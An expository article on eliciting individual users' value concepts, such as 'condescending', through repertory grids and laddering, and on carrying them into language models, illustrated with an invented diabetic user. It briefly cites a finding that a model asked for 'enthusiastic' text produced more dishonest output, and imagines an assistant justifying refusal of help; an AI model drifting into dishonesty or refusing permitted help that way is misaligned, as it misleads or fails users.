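# Eliciting ordinary users' own value concepts to steer AI models

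## What a personal value concept is and how it reaches a model

A value concept is a distinction a person uses to judge something as better or worse, in their own sense of the words. Someone who calls a chatbot's reply "preachy", or scrolls past a post because it is "condescending", is using one. Eliciting a value concept means using comparisons and questions to help the person express it clearly enough that somebody else could apply it. Clinical psychologists developed techniques for this in the 1950s, and market researchers and builders of expert systems later borrowed them. The newer idea is to give the result to an AI system, especially a language model (a program that learns to produce text by training on large amounts of it), so that it behaves the way a particular user wants.

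Ordinary users have few ways to get their own value concepts into a model. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey of the field, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, that most end users have little influence on how developers design these systems. They list some exceptions: fine-tuning, which means training a model further on new examples and takes real effort, and lighter features such as a personal store of things for the model to remember. A user could try all of these and still not know whether the model's concept of "condescending" matches theirs. The practical questions are therefore whether an elicited concept is reliable enough to act on, and how to check that.

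Joan, an invented user, is the example throughout. She is 61, has had type 2 diabetes for twenty years, and asks an AI assistant about her medication most weeks. She also reads a busy patients' forum. She wants the assistant to stop giving her "condescending" replies and a filter that hides condescending posts from her forum feed. She dislikes it when the assistant opens by praising her for asking, but a blunt "no, that dose is too high" doesn't bother her. Her brother, also invented, likes the praise and finds the blunt answer condescending.

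Real users make complaints like Joan's. In the study *Rewriting the Self* (2026), people had an AI rewrite their own words in a more positive light, and some found the results "patronizing". One participant compared a line about recognizing that their emotions were valid to something a psychologist would tell them. Another objected that the AI knew nothing about them beyond the text they had typed, and a third thought it presumptuous for the AI to write in the first person as if it understood them completely. These complaints are similar, and it isn't obvious whether they express one concept or three.

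### One word, several concepts

*Don't Patronize Me!* (Pérez-Almendros, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert, 2020) studied condescension in 10,637 paragraphs about potentially vulnerable groups, such as refugees and homeless people, from news stories in 20 countries. The researchers counted a paragraph as patronizing or condescending if its language showed a superior attitude towards such a group or depicted its members with pity. Openly offensive language didn't count. Two expert annotators labelled every paragraph, and a third settled the worst disagreements.

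The two expert annotators reached a kappa of 41%. Kappa is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance would produce, and 100% when they always agree. Leaving out every paragraph that either annotator had marked as borderline raised it to 61%. Kappa is much lower than the raw agreement rate (9,182 agreements and 1,457 disagreements) because most of the paragraphs contained no condescension, and two people who rarely say "yes" will often agree by chance. In 590 cases, one annotator saw clear condescension where the other saw none.

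Annotators sometimes agree more than this. Wang and Potts's *TalkDown* (2019) deals with comments and replies on Reddit, where one person talks down to another directly. Two in-house annotators reached a kappa of 0.613 on a five-point scale, and 0.732 after the researchers merged the scale into three points. Direct condescension may be easier to spot than a pitying tone in a newspaper. In-house annotators may also have shared an understanding of the task that strangers would lack.

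Neither project was designed to capture what Joan means. *Patronizing and Condescending Language Detection in English and Mandarin* (2026) still uses the news definition and dataset, and gives a businessman's appeal to better-off families to "adopt poor families" as an example of condescension. Joan might see nothing wrong with that appeal, and the chirpy praise she can't stand is mostly outside what the news annotators were looking for. A filter trained on their labels could score well on their test and still leave her feed full of posts she wanted removed.

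Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, tested whether people hold different concepts for the same word or share one concept and answer carelessly. They gave each of 1,799 people a single target, either an animal or a US politician, and asked which of two others was more similar to it (is a finch more like a whale or a penguin?). Each person saw 36 pairs, and every pair came up twice. People repeated their own answer 88% of the time, but two people picked at random agreed only about 50% of the time, a gap too large for carelessness to explain. From the way the answers clustered, Marti and colleagues estimated that people hold at least ten to thirty measurably different concepts for even a common noun.

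They also asked participants to guess how many people out of 100 would give the same answer. The guesses stayed around two thirds over most of the range, even for answers that almost nobody shared. If the same is true of words like "condescending", Joan and a developer will both assume that the developer knows what she means by it. The result may not carry over exactly, since nobody in the experiment judged a word of that sort. But participants did divide into more groups over the politicians than over the animals, which suggests that concepts with values attached vary more.

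One person can also use the same word with different meanings. *Centroid analysis* cites work by Johns on the writing of 500 Reddit users, whose word meanings varied between people and between topics for the same person. Joan may mean something slightly different by "condescending" in an answer about insulin than in a forum argument about diets.

In *Comparing Conceptual Structures*, Shaw and Gaines named these mismatches while working out how to combine several experts' knowledge in one computer system. They called it "conflict" when people use the same term for different distinctions, as Joan and her brother do, and "correspondence" when people use different terms for the same distinction. Correspondence is easier to overlook. For example, another forum member who complains about "preachy" posts may be rejecting the same posts Joan calls condescending. Shaw and Gaines warned against forcing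 a false consensus on the assumption that one vocabulary must be correct.

A language model can also interpret a word differently from the people who use it. In *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025) studied a word's "operational semantics", or how the model's output changes when the word appears in the request. They computed a vector approximating this change for each phrase, then looked for pairs of phrases whose vectors were very similar or very dissimilar when human annotators expected otherwise. They tested these mismatches on actual requests. When they asked Llama 3 8B for "enthusiastic" text, the result was more "dishonest" than its ordinary output 97% of the time. When they asked it to edit text to be "humorous", the result was more "demeaning" every time.

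Llama 3 8B is a small model from 2024, and newer models may not share these quirks. But in any model, the effect of an instruction like "don't be condescending" depends on what the model learned to associate with "condescending" in training, and Joan can't tell what that is from the word itself.

### Kelly's account of personal meaning

The three elicitation techniques that matter most here (repertory grids, laddering and card sorts) are all popular with followers of personal construct theory, which the American clinical psychologist George Kelly published in 1955. Kelly thought of people as scientists of a sort, who form hypotheses about what will happen and revise them when events prove them wrong. The University of Calgary's *Introduction to PCP* quotes him as saying that people look at the world through "transparent templets" that they make themselves and try to fit over what they find.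 Kelly called these templets constructs. He held that every construct has two ends, so we can only know what people mean by a word if we know what they are contrasting it with. Robert Neimeyer and Sara Bridges give an example in *Personal Construct Theory*, in the Internet Encyclopaedia of Personal Construct Psychology: "laid back" means something different to a person whose opposite is "ambitious" than to one whose opposite is "uptight". Kelly also insisted that all our present interpretations are "subject to revision or replacement" (quoted in Chiari (2020), *Fundamental Postulate (Kelly)*).

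In the vocabulary of Kelly and his followers, the examples that a person compares or rates are elements. In therapy these are usually people. The George Kelly Society's *Repertory Grid Methods*, for example, describes someone who compares mother, father and self, and arrives at the construct "trusting of people" against "suspicious of their motives". For Joan the elements would be posts and replies, and one of her constructs might be "talks down to me" against "treats me as capable". That construct would be elicited, because it came from her. If a researcher or a piece of software had offered her the two ends, it would be supplied. *A Manual for the Repertory Grid* accepts supplied constructs for studies that look for patterns across large groups, but recommends eliciting constructs to understand an individual, because labels chosen by the investigator are a poor guide to what a person means.

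### From the person to the model

Getting Joan's concept into a model takes four stages. Somebody draws the concept out of her, writes it down, applies it to the model, and checks the result. The written form could be a definition, a list of rules, or a set of posts that Joan has marked.

The sequence closely follows one that social scientists use to measure things like democracy or media bias. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recommend it for evaluating generative AI. Researchers start with the broad range of meanings a concept has, narrow it to an explicit definition, build instruments that apply the definition, and then question both the instruments and the results. The paper's worked example is text that demeans social groups. Researchers might define it by a set of linguistic patterns, such as likening a group to animals, and count how often the patterns occur. Members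 of those groups might reply that the list leaves out something important, such as calling people with disabilities "inspirational".

Wallach and colleagues care most about keeping the definition separate from the instrument, because the two go wrong in different ways. Suppose Joan's filter hides the wrong posts. The written definition may not capture what she meant, or it may capture it and the filter may apply it badly. More training data could help with the second problem but not the first. They complain that machine-learning researchers often jump straight from a vague concept to an instrument, and a user who types "don't be condescending" without defining it is doing much the same.

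The third stage can take several forms. A classifier is a model that decides whether an item falls under a concept, or how strongly, and Joan's feed filter would be one. Her assistant instead needs a change to its policy, the rule by which a model produces its outputs (here, mostly how it replies). Prompting tries to change the replies by giving the model written instructions along with the user's question. Activation steering adds a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activations, while the model is working, to make a concept more or less present in the output. A reward model scores outputs by how much a person is likely to prefer them, usually after training on choices people have made between pairs of outputs. Developers can then train the assistant towards higher scores.

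For the fourth stage, Joan needs held-out cases, meaning posts and replies she has judged herself and nobody has used to build or tune the system. Wallach and colleagues point out that abstract concepts have no labels that everyone accepts, so there is normally no answer key. A personal concept is easier in one respect, because Joan is the authority on what she means. But she may mark a post as condescending in March and the same post as fine in May.

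### When the same person answers differently

It helps to distinguish four properties. Reliability is the degree to which a procedure gives the same result when the person has not changed. Stability is a property of the person, the degree to which Joan's concept or judgement stays the same over time. Validity is the degree to which the procedure captures what it is meant to capture, here Joan's own sense of the word. Elicitation bias occurs when the way Joan is asked systematically affects what she reports.

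Reliability is necessary for validity but doesn't guarantee it, as *How much habituation is enough?* notes. If a questionnaire offers Joan only "polite" and "rude", she may give the same answers every month without ever getting to say what annoys her. Her answers would be reliable but biased by the way they were elicited. A condescension filter built from them would also fail one of the tests Wallach and colleagues describe, discriminant validity, which requires a measure of one thing to be distinguishable from measures of other things. The filter would hide every rude post and nothing else, so it would be measuring rudeness rather than condescension.

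The usual way to estimate reliability is to ask twice. The test-retest coefficient is the correlation between the two sessions, and by convention about 0.7 is acceptable, 0.8 good and 0.9 excellent. Groh (2025), in *On the Unreliability of Test–Retest Reliability*, shows why the number is hard to read. Classical test theory splits each score into a true part and a random error, and defines reliability as the true part's share of the total variance. If the true part can itself change between sessions, then, with equal variances in both sessions, the algebra gives

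test-retest coefficient = stability × reliability

If a procedure with a reliability of 0.9 is used on something with a stability of 0.8, the result is 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8). As an estimate of reliability, that is 0.18 too low, and it makes an excellent procedure look barely acceptable.

Errors can push the number the other way. If Joan remembers some of her March ratings and repeats them in May, slips included, the errors in the two sessions are correlated, and the formula gains a second term: the correlation between the errors, times one minus the reliability. Groh derives all this for many people who take one test, but the algebra is the same for one person who rates many posts. With invented numbers for Joan, three quite different histories lead to the same coefficient:

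| What happened between March and May | Reliability | Stability | Correlation of errors | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good procedure, but Joan's concept moved | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Noisy procedure, Joan unchanged | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Noisier procedure, Joan unchanged but remembering old ratings | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.72 |

The right response depends on which of these happened, and the 0.72 alone isn't enough to tell. If her concept changed, someone should elicit it again and update the filter. If the procedure is noisy, repeating it will only produce more noise, so she needs a better procedure or more ratings to average over. In the last case, the coefficient makes the procedure look better than it is.

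Researchers often leave this unresolved. *Evaluating the measurement properties of patient-reported outcome measures for young adults*, a systematic review of health questionnaires, defines test-retest reliability for patients "who have not changed". Nine of the studies it covers reported this reliability, and the reviewers rated all nine as doubtful, partly because nobody could tell whether the patients had changed between tests.

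Asking at two different intervals can partly separate noise in Joan's ratings from change in her concept. She could rate some posts twice in one sitting, when her concept has had little time to change, and again two months later. If the correlation is 0.9 within the sitting and 0.72 across the two months, dividing 0.72 by 0.9 suggests a stability of about 0.8. However, Joan is more likely to remember her earlier ratings within one sitting, which inflates the correlation meant to measure noise alone.

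Rating posts can also change the concept. After thirty posts, Joan may notice that she minds praise from people who have never had to inject themselves, but not from other patients, and start marking accordingly. This is concept revision, a change in a person's concept while they judge examples of it, and Kelly would have expected it. For anyone building the filter, this means her first thirty labels and her next thirty may reflect two different concepts.

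## Repertory grids: finding concepts by comparing examples

If you ask Joan directly what she means by "condescending", she may be able to give little more than a synonym. A repertory grid starts from examples instead. Joan compares actual replies a few at a time, says how they differ, and then rates every reply on each difference. The result is a table with a column for each reply, a row for each difference (called a "construct"), and her ratings in the cells. Kelly invented the method for clinical interviews, in which clients compared people in their lives. Other researchers have since used it to compare lessons, holiday resorts and long-playing records.

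### Building the grid

Joan first needs elements, and the obvious choice is real replies to her questions about medication, some that annoyed her and some that didn't. They should be similar enough that each construct applies to all of them. Someone comparing friends may come up with "interested in car maintenance" against "interested in home decorating", which doesn't help describe a friend who likes neither. Mixing replies about insulin with forum posts about diets would give Joan more constructs that apply to only some of the elements.

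She then looks at three replies together and answers a question that has hardly changed since Kelly. For *Construing motherhood across generations in Taiwan’s social transition* (2026), interviewers gave mothers sets of three elements, such as "ideal mother", "my child" and "mother-in-law", and asked for an important way in which two were alike and different from the third. Three is the smallest number that can show both a likeness and a contrast, and Kelly thought every construct needed both. Joan might say that two of her three replies "talk down to me".

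Some people find it awkward to compare three things at once. Frost and Braine, who used grids in market research, switched to pairs for tastes because people couldn't keep three flavours in mind and their palates tired. *Indicators of Event Integration in Repertory Grids and Ladders* (Herrán-Alonso, Winter and colleagues, 2025) also used pairs, in an online survey of 101 UK students about the pandemic. Each student made ten comparisons between "self now" and something else, such as "self before the pandemic" or a person who thought the pandemic was planned. AI replies can run to several paragraphs, so pairs may suit Joan too.

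Next she names the opposite end. If the interviewer only asks how the third reply is different, her answer may not be an opposite. Epting and colleagues got clearer opposites in 1971 by asking for them directly. A person's own opposite isn't always the dictionary's. The dictionary opposite of "ambitious" is "unambitious", but someone with bad memories of an office might say "does not trample on colleagues". That answer reveals much more about what the person values, but it also makes people harder to rate, because somebody can be ambitious without trampling on anyone.

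*The quantitative side of the Repertory Grid Technique* (Karapanos and Martens, 2008) describes the same trouble with grids about products, where people often needed prompting to produce a true opposite. In one of their studies, 67% of the constructs were plain negations ("practical" against "impractical") and 16% had ends that weren't opposites ("easy" against "powerful" would be an example). In a study by Hassenzahl and Wessler, the figures were 35% and 39%. Karapanos and Martens suspect that the instructions contributed to the difference, as did showing their own participants only sketches while Hassenzahl and Wessler's used working prototypes. Constructs with mismatched ends can still be useful. Resnick and Landfield found in 1961 that people could apply them consistently, though less consistently than conventional constructs.

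Joan carries on with new sets of replies until she runs out of constructs, which usually happens after ten to twenty. It's worth letting her finish. In 27 grids from science teachers, the construct that mattered most to the teacher came from the first third of the list 8 times, the middle third 12 times and the last third 16 times. (Ties for first place push the total above 27.)

The labels need checking before use. One of those teachers contrasted "encourage interest" with "drollness". The interviewer took this to mean dry humour, but she meant making science seem like a lot of mechanical exercises. People can also forget what they meant by a label. Karapanos and Martens found that by the rating stage participants often couldn't recall the context in which a construct had come up. A student teacher in a 1977 study by Pope said they "couldn't remember what was meant by each construct". Karapanos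 and Martens recommend first going through the list with the person to remove duplicates and reword anything unclear. Joan could also note which replies prompted each construct.

The last step is to rate every element on every construct. In the George Kelly Society's example, a grid with 10 elements and 15 constructs takes 150 ratings. One science teacher spent 70 minutes on a 15-by-15 grid. Another finished a slightly larger one in 50 minutes, but gave many extreme ratings and seemed to want to get it over with. Joan also needs a way to mark when a construct doesn't apply to a reply. Otherwise she will probably rate the reply at the midpoint, where it looks like a moderate case.

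### A small grid, worked through

Suppose Joan has picked out six replies, all invented here:

- Reply A begins "What a great question!" and explains what insulin is.
- Reply B is "No, that dose is too high."
- Reply C gives a safe range, says why, and takes account of her last kidney test.
- Reply D tells her she is doing brilliantly and should talk to her doctor.
- Reply E goes straight into a list of warnings, starting with keeping insulin in the fridge.
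- Reply F asks what she did the last time this happened, then suggests a change.

She comes up with four constructs, fewer than she would in practice, and rates each reply from 1 (the left-hand end fits) to 5 (the right-hand end fits).

| 1 | A | B | C | D | E | F | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks down to me | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | Treats me as capable |
| Pats me on the head | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 | Gets on with the answer |
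| Blunt | 4 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | Cushioned |
| Could be for anybody | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 5 | Written for someone with my history |

A correlation between two rows tells us how closely Joan's use of one construct follows her use of the other. Take the first two. Both rows average 3, so we subtract 3 from every rating. The first row becomes −2, 2, 2, −2, −1, 1 and the second becomes −2, 2, 1, −2, 1, 0. Multiplying the rows together column by column and adding up gives 4 + 4 + 2 + 4 − 1 + 0 = 13. The squares in the first row add up to 18 and those in the second to 14, so

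r = 13 / √(18 × 14) = 0.82

The highest possible value is 1, so this is a strong relationship. Replies that pat Joan on the head mostly talk down to her as well. The exception is reply E, which contributes the −1. It contains no praise and gets on with the answer, but it still talks down to Joan by telling her to keep her insulin in the fridge when she has had diabetes for twenty years. A filter that checked only for praise would miss replies like E.

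The grid doesn't show whether being patted on the head is what Joan means by condescension. "Could be for anybody" also correlates with "talks down to me", at 0.82, and either one, or neither, could explain her reaction. The correlation with "blunt" against "cushioned" is −0.67, so the more a reply cushions its message, the more it tends to talk down to her. For her brother, who finds bluntness condescending, that correlation would probably be positive.

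With only six replies, changing one rating can also shift a correlation noticeably. If Joan had given reply E a 2 instead of a 4 for getting on with the answer, the correlation of 0.82 would have been 0.97. A correlation describes only the elements in the grid. One teacher illustrated this in a seminar by making up a grid that placed Margaret Thatcher close to the "male" end of "male–female". The teacher did this by making that construct correlate strongly with several stereotyped ones about being a person of action.

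Joan also needs to say where on each line she would like a reply to be. A construct is a value concept only if she judges things better or worse by it, and the best place may not be at either end. People often think the middle of "extrovert–introvert" is most desirable. Joan may likewise want replies that are neither very blunt nor very cushioned. A correlation won't reveal that, because it assumes a straight-line relationship.

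### Whether the same constructs return

Would Joan produce the same constructs if she repeated the procedure two weeks later with fresh replies? In a similar test, reported by Kelly, Hunt gave students two different lists of roles to match with people they knew, and about 70% of the constructs were common to both. In 1961, Fjeld and Landfield asked students to repeat the procedure after two weeks and found correlations near 0.80, whether or not the students named the same people the second time.

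This is encouraging because it suggests that constructs belong to the person more than to the particular examples. If Joan comes up with "talks down to me" when comparing six replies, she probably will again with another six. But about 30% of the constructs appeared in only one of the two sessions. Some of those may be distinctions that were invented on the spot to satisfy the interviewer, so I would be wary of building a filter on a construct that appeared only once.

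Counting how many constructs recur also takes judgement. If Joan says "talks down to me" in March and "treats me like a child" in May, somebody has to decide whether that is one construct or two. Shaw and Gaines called the use of two terms for one distinction "correspondence", and it can occur within one person. A person can also repeat a label but mean something different by it, or repeat a whole list that leaves out the same important concept both times.

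### Whether the ratings return

Even if Joan comes up with "talks down to me" every time, she may not apply it to the same replies. Fjeld and Landfield also tested this by asking students to place 15 acquaintances on 15 of the students' own constructs, choosing one end, the other end, "not able to decide" or "not applicable". When the students repeated the task two weeks later, 83% of the placements were the same.

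Finer ratings and rankings are less reliable. As *A Manual for the Repertory Grid* points out, the technique isn't standardized like other psychological tests, so it has no single reliability figure. In the studies published by the early 1980s, the middle retest figure is about 0.60. Fransella and Bannister's 1977 review gave a typical range of 0.60 to 0.80. These figures come from several kinds of measure. Some compare the ratings themselves, and many compare the relationships between constructs, such as whether "talks down to me" is still associated with "pats me on the head".

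Individuals also differ widely from these averages. Mair and Boyd (1967) repeated grids after two weeks and looked at how the constructs "like self", "like father" and "like mother" related to the others. The average retest correlations ranged from 0.43 to 0.72, but individual correlations ranged from −0.56 to 0.93. A negative correlation means that constructs which went together strongly the first time tended to go together weakly, or in opposite directions, the second time. Joan could be anywhere in that range, so we can't trust her grid just because the group average is respectable.

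Much of this inconsistency seems to be noise in the procedure rather than real change. Gathercole and colleagues (1970) had 53 people complete three grids in a single session, each with eight elements and eight constructs. The median retest figure was 0.72, and the range was 0.08 to 0.91. Few people can have changed their outlook within the session, so most of the shortfall from perfect consistency must be noise. When the researchers swapped in a parallel set of elements, the median fell only slightly, to 0.66. Bavelas and colleagues (1976) found a median of 0.53 for a range of grid measures. Most of these were at least as repeatable after three weeks as after shorter gaps, which also points to noise. However, Lansdown's 1975 study of 59 children found that consistency fell as the gap between grids lengthened. The gaps ranged from under half an hour in many cases to about a week.

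The choice of elements affects how consistently people rank them. Bannister and Mair (1968) had people rank common objects on physical constructs and got an average consistency of 0.93 after six weeks. Consistency was 0.86 with ten photographs of strangers and constructs about personality, and 0.56 in another study with fifteen photographs. People can pick out the extremes reliably, but a larger set contains more middling cases whose order is close to arbitrary. The same problem would affect a filter for Joan, since most of the posts it could get wrong are near her borderline.

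People also rate definite examples more consistently than vague ones. In a small study, teachers rated either pupils they knew, specific teaching situations or general descriptions of teaching, and repeated the ratings a week later. The median stability scores were 0.87, 0.83 and 0.81. Each score is one minus the total change in the ratings as a share of the largest possible change, not a correlation. Somebody who re-rated at random would still score about 0.5 if the original ratings were spread evenly over the scale, so 0.81 is less impressive than it looks. The difference between pupils and the other two categories was statistically significant, which is a reason to have Joan rate saved replies instead of "the way it usually talks to me".

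Rating replies one at a time adds noise. Karapanos and Martens cite an experiment by de Ridder in which people judged the same images within larger sets skewed towards either high or low quality. The other images in the set appreciably affected the judgements unless people compared images directly. Karapanos and Martens therefore prefer paired comparisons to rating scales, although paired comparisons take longer when there are many replies and constructs.

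Low consistency between two sets of ratings can result from a simple mistake. In another study, ten teachers rated pupils twice, a week apart, and one of them apparently reversed the ends of one construct the second time. That construct, one of eleven, lowered the consistency of the relationships between constructs to 0.50. Without it, the figure was 0.96. If Joan's retest shows low consistency, it makes sense to check for a reversed scale before deciding that her concept has changed.

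#### The 0.95 that isn't about individuals

The most favorable stability figure in this literature is a correlation of 0.95, which Sperlinger reported in 1976 for grids completed an average of nearly eight months apart. Sperlinger measured how far each person placed themselves from eleven other people, such as a former close friend and someone "hard to get along with". Sperlinger then averaged these distances across everyone tested, 25 people the first time and 18 the second, and correlated the two sets of averages. The result shows that people in general have a very steady tendency to place themselves close to those they like and far from those they don't.

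For the 18 individuals who completed both grids, the average correlation was 0.57, and four had correlations between −0.06 and 0.18. The participants also produced new constructs the second time, so even the high individual correlations don't show whether a person applied a particular construct in the same way. For Joan's purposes, the 0.57 is much more relevant than the 0.95, and it is close to what the other studies found.

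#### Elicited and supplied constructs

Supplied constructs tend to give more consistent results on retests than elicited ones. Gathercole and colleagues found a significant difference. In a 1963 study by Tripodi and Bieri, the one-week reliability of cognitive complexity (roughly, how many different distinctions a person makes) was 0.86 with supplied constructs and 0.76 with elicited ones.

Gathercole's comparison has a serious flaw, though, because the two groups differed in more than the source of their constructs. The people given constructs were psychiatric in-patients, unlike those who supplied their own. The supplied constructs were also highly evaluative, which may have made them easier to apply, just as it is easier to decide whether a reply is good or bad than whether it treats you as capable.

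A developer who chose constructs by their retest figures alone might therefore replace Joan's with "helpful" against "unhelpful". Her ratings would probably become steadier, but they would no longer distinguish a condescending reply from one that is merely wrong, and that distinction was the reason for asking her.

### Stable grids with unstable constructs

Later studies report much better figures, mostly for a different kind of measure. Smith (2000), in *The Reliability and Validity of Structural Measures Derived from Repertory Grids*, interviewed twenty primary school teachers three times over a year. The retest correlation over twelve months was 0.87 for a measure called intensity and 0.73 for the share of variance that the first factor explains. The average coefficient of convergence, which compares the pattern of relationships between constructs in two grids, was 0.77. In another study,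 82 Spanish and American participants completed grids four times, and retest correlations for such measures were most often around 0.85 over periods of up to a month.

These are structural measures, which describe how a person's constructs relate to one another. Intensity, as Herrán-Alonso and colleagues calculate it, is the average squared correlation between pairs of constructs. For Joan's small grid, it is 0.49. The first-factor measure is the share of the variation in the ratings that a single underlying pattern can account for. The two measures correlated at 0.89 to 0.95 in Smith's data, so the fact that both are stable is closer to one finding than two.

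Neither measure depends on what the constructs are about. *A Manual for the Repertory Grid* treats this as an advantage, since it allows comparisons between people whose constructs and elements differ. But Joan could replace all four of her constructs and still have an intensity of 0.49. Bieri's older complexity index has the same limitation. According to the *Manual*, it counts how often an element gets the same rating on two constructs.

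The coefficient of convergence reflects which constructs go together, but it doesn't always show a change that matters. Suppose that by May Joan has changed her mind about replies E and F, and gives each the four ratings she gave the other in March. The correlations between constructs stay the same, because the grid has the same six columns of numbers in a different order. Intensity is still 0.49 and the coefficient of convergence is a perfect 1.00. But reply E has gone from 2 to 4 on "talks down to me" against "treats me as capable", and reply F has gone from 4 to 2. The row for "could be for anybody" correlates only 0.36 with its March version.

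Something like this happened in a psychotherapy group that Fransella and Joyston-Bechal followed for a year. The patients rated themselves and one another five times on twenty supplied constructs. The relationships between the constructs did not change significantly, but the patients' views of individual group members changed markedly. An analysis of only the relationships between constructs would have missed this change.

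In Smith (1997), *Methodological issues in the exploration of teacher thinking about reading*, the thesis behind the later paper, the teachers recognised the clusters that a computer had found in their grids, which is some evidence that structural measures capture something real. The meaning of these measures is less clear. Herrán-Alonso and colleagues describe a dispute over whether high intensity shows that a person has integrated different ideas or makes few distinctions, and they find no robust evidence from outside measures for the usual interpretations. The study of 82 people also suggested that constructs gradually became more tightly connected over repeated grids, so completing grids may itself change the results. A high retest correlation wouldn't reveal this if everybody's score rose by a similar amount.

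Correlations for single constructs have the same problem. If Joan became stricter and moved every reply one point towards "talks down to me", her new ratings would still correlate at 1.00 with her old ones, provided the scale had room for the change. But a filter that hid everything below 3 would need to hide more posts than before.

A more useful retest for Joan would focus on the construct she wants to act on. She could rate twenty or thirty saved replies twice, without seeing her first ratings the second time. Someone could then calculate the correlation between the two sets of ratings and count how many replies had crossed her threshold for filtering. It would also help to ask her about each of those replies, since she may have changed her mind, misread the scale or forgotten what the label meant.

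## Laddering: asking why a concept matters

Joan's grid didn't show what she minds about a condescending reply, or why. Laddering is an interview technique for finding out. The interviewer takes one of her constructs, asks which end she prefers and why it matters to her, then asks why that answer matters, and continues until she has nothing to add. Her reasons could help the assistant with replies unlike any she has rated.

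### Hinkle's procedure

Dennis Hinkle devised laddering for a PhD thesis in 1965. According to *Hinkle's theory of construct implications*, an entry in the Internet Encyclopaedia of Personal Construct Psychology, Hinkle complained to George Kelly, the thesis supervisor, that Kelly had never made clear what a personal construct was, and Kelly suggested that Hinkle work it out. Hinkle concluded that the meaning of a construct lies in what it implies and what implies it. He also argued that people resist changing their more abstract constructs, and wanted a way to reach these from everyday distinctions. Fay Fransella notes in *Laddering*, another entry in the Encyclopaedia, that the technique has no formal instructions.

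Korenini's *Conducting Consistent Laddering Interviews Using CLAD* illustrates the usual steps with an example about jobs. The interviewer starts from a construct that came up when the participant compared elements, such as "wide area of expertise" against "narrow area of expertise". The interviewer asks why the participant prefers the wide one, and the participant answers that it makes a person "not expendable". The interviewer then asks for the opposite ("expendable") and why being not expendable matters. The participant answers "financial stability", with "insecurity" as its opposite, and the ladder ends there because the participant has no further reason to give.

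Joan's ladder might look like this, reading from the bottom up:

| Preferred end | Opposite end |
|---|---|
| I stay independent | Other people run my life |
| I make my own decisions about my insulin | I wait for somebody to decide for me |
| Gives me the numbers and the reasons | Fobs me off |
| Treats me as capable | Talks down to me |

If Joan gave two reasons at any point, the interviewer would follow up both, and the ladder would fork. Sometimes a person can't choose between the two ends. Joan wants replies that are neither very blunt nor very cushioned, so asking her "why do you prefer blunt?" wouldn't work. Robert Neimeyer developed a variant, dialectical laddering, for cases where both ends have drawbacks.

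The interviewer can also go down the ladder by asking "in what way?" instead of "why?". If asked in what way a reply treats her as capable, Joan might say that it skips things she has known for twenty years, or that it asks what she did the last time this happened. Someone could check a reply for these signs without knowing anything else about her.

The top of the ladder is much harder to use. An assistant told only that Joan values her independence could justify almost any reply, even refusing to help so that she learns to manage alone. Her brother might also say he wants to stay independent, and that a bit of praise gives him the confidence to do so. They would then agree on the top rung but want opposite replies. For a filter or an instruction, the most useful rung is probably the highest one that still separates good replies from bad ones. For Joan, that seems to be "gives me the numbers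 and the reasons", although that rung has a problem of its own.

### The marketing version

Market researchers took up laddering in the 1980s. In Thomas Reynolds and Jonathan Gutman's version, a ladder runs from a product's attributes, through the consequences of using it, to personal values. One of their airline ladders went from aircraft type to more space, physical comfort, getting more done, accomplishment and self-esteem. The marketing papers often cite Kelly but never Hinkle, according to the Internet Encyclopaedia of Personal Construct Psychology.

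Joan's ladder fits this scheme well enough. Giving the numbers is an attribute of a reply, making her own decisions is a consequence, and independence is a value. "Value" is narrower here than in "value concept", which includes even the bottom rung, "treats me as capable".

Reynolds and Gutman also added a way to combine many people's ladders. Researchers group similar answers under shared codes, then count how often each code leads to each of the others. They record these counts in a table called an implication matrix. Finally, they draw the links whose counts reach a cut-off in a diagram called a hierarchical value map.

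#### Open interviews and structured forms

Soft laddering is an open interview in which people answer in their own way and can give several reasons at once. Hard laddering makes them complete one ladder at a time, each answer more abstract than the last, so it can be done with a questionnaire. Some hard versions also supply the possible answers. In *Online measurement of mental representation of complex spatial decision problems*, for example, the hard version showed members of a Dutch household panel ready-made attributes and benefits, which they only had to recognise, while an alternative technique began with open questions.

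Soft and hard laddering studies have reached different conclusions about whether people's reasons form a hierarchy. In *A hard look at hard laddering*, Phillips and Reynolds (2009) compared a series of these studies and reclassified the coded answers. They attributed the disagreement to studies that had violated the method's assumptions, and concluded in favor of laddering. Reynolds had a stake in that conclusion because he helped develop the marketing version, but he and Phillips also called for more work to validate both kinds.

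Soft laddering is the usual recommendation for exploratory studies with fewer than fifty people. It also suits Joan better, since a form with preset answers is unlikely to include keeping insulin in the fridge.

### Whether the answers form a hierarchy

Laddering assumes that each "why" takes the person up a level. But an interviewer who only asks "why is that important to you?" will get a chain of answers from almost anyone, however their thinking is structured. Van Rekom and Wierenga (2002), in *Means-End Relations*, point out that such an interview gives people no chance to say both that A leads to B and that B leads to A. Two-way links still appear when researchers combine many people's ladders. In a 1995 weight-loss study by Pieters and colleagues, physical appearance led to self-esteem about as often as the reverse.

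Van Rekom and Wierenga tested the assumption by asking about each direction separately. They first used ordinary laddering to interview twenty Dutch students about their preferences among employers. They took the eleven concepts that the students most often gave as reasons, such as "feel fine" and "personal development", and asked another 136 students whether each concept was a means to each of the others. These students answered in a grid of 110 questions, which covered every pair in both directions.

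In a hierarchy, a "yes" in one direction should make a "yes" in the other less likely. For each student, van Rekom and Wierenga estimated a parameter ρ, defined by

exp(ρ) = (odds that A leads to B, if B leads to A) / (odds that A leads to B, if B does not lead to A)

The estimate adjusts for how often the student uses each concept as a means or an end. A negative ρ indicates a hierarchy, and zero means the answers in the two directions are unrelated. The average was 1.20, so a "yes" in one direction raised the odds of a "yes" in the other by a factor of about 3.3. But students varied widely. Of the 126 whose ρ could be estimated, 70 leaned towards two-way links and 45 towards a hierarchy.

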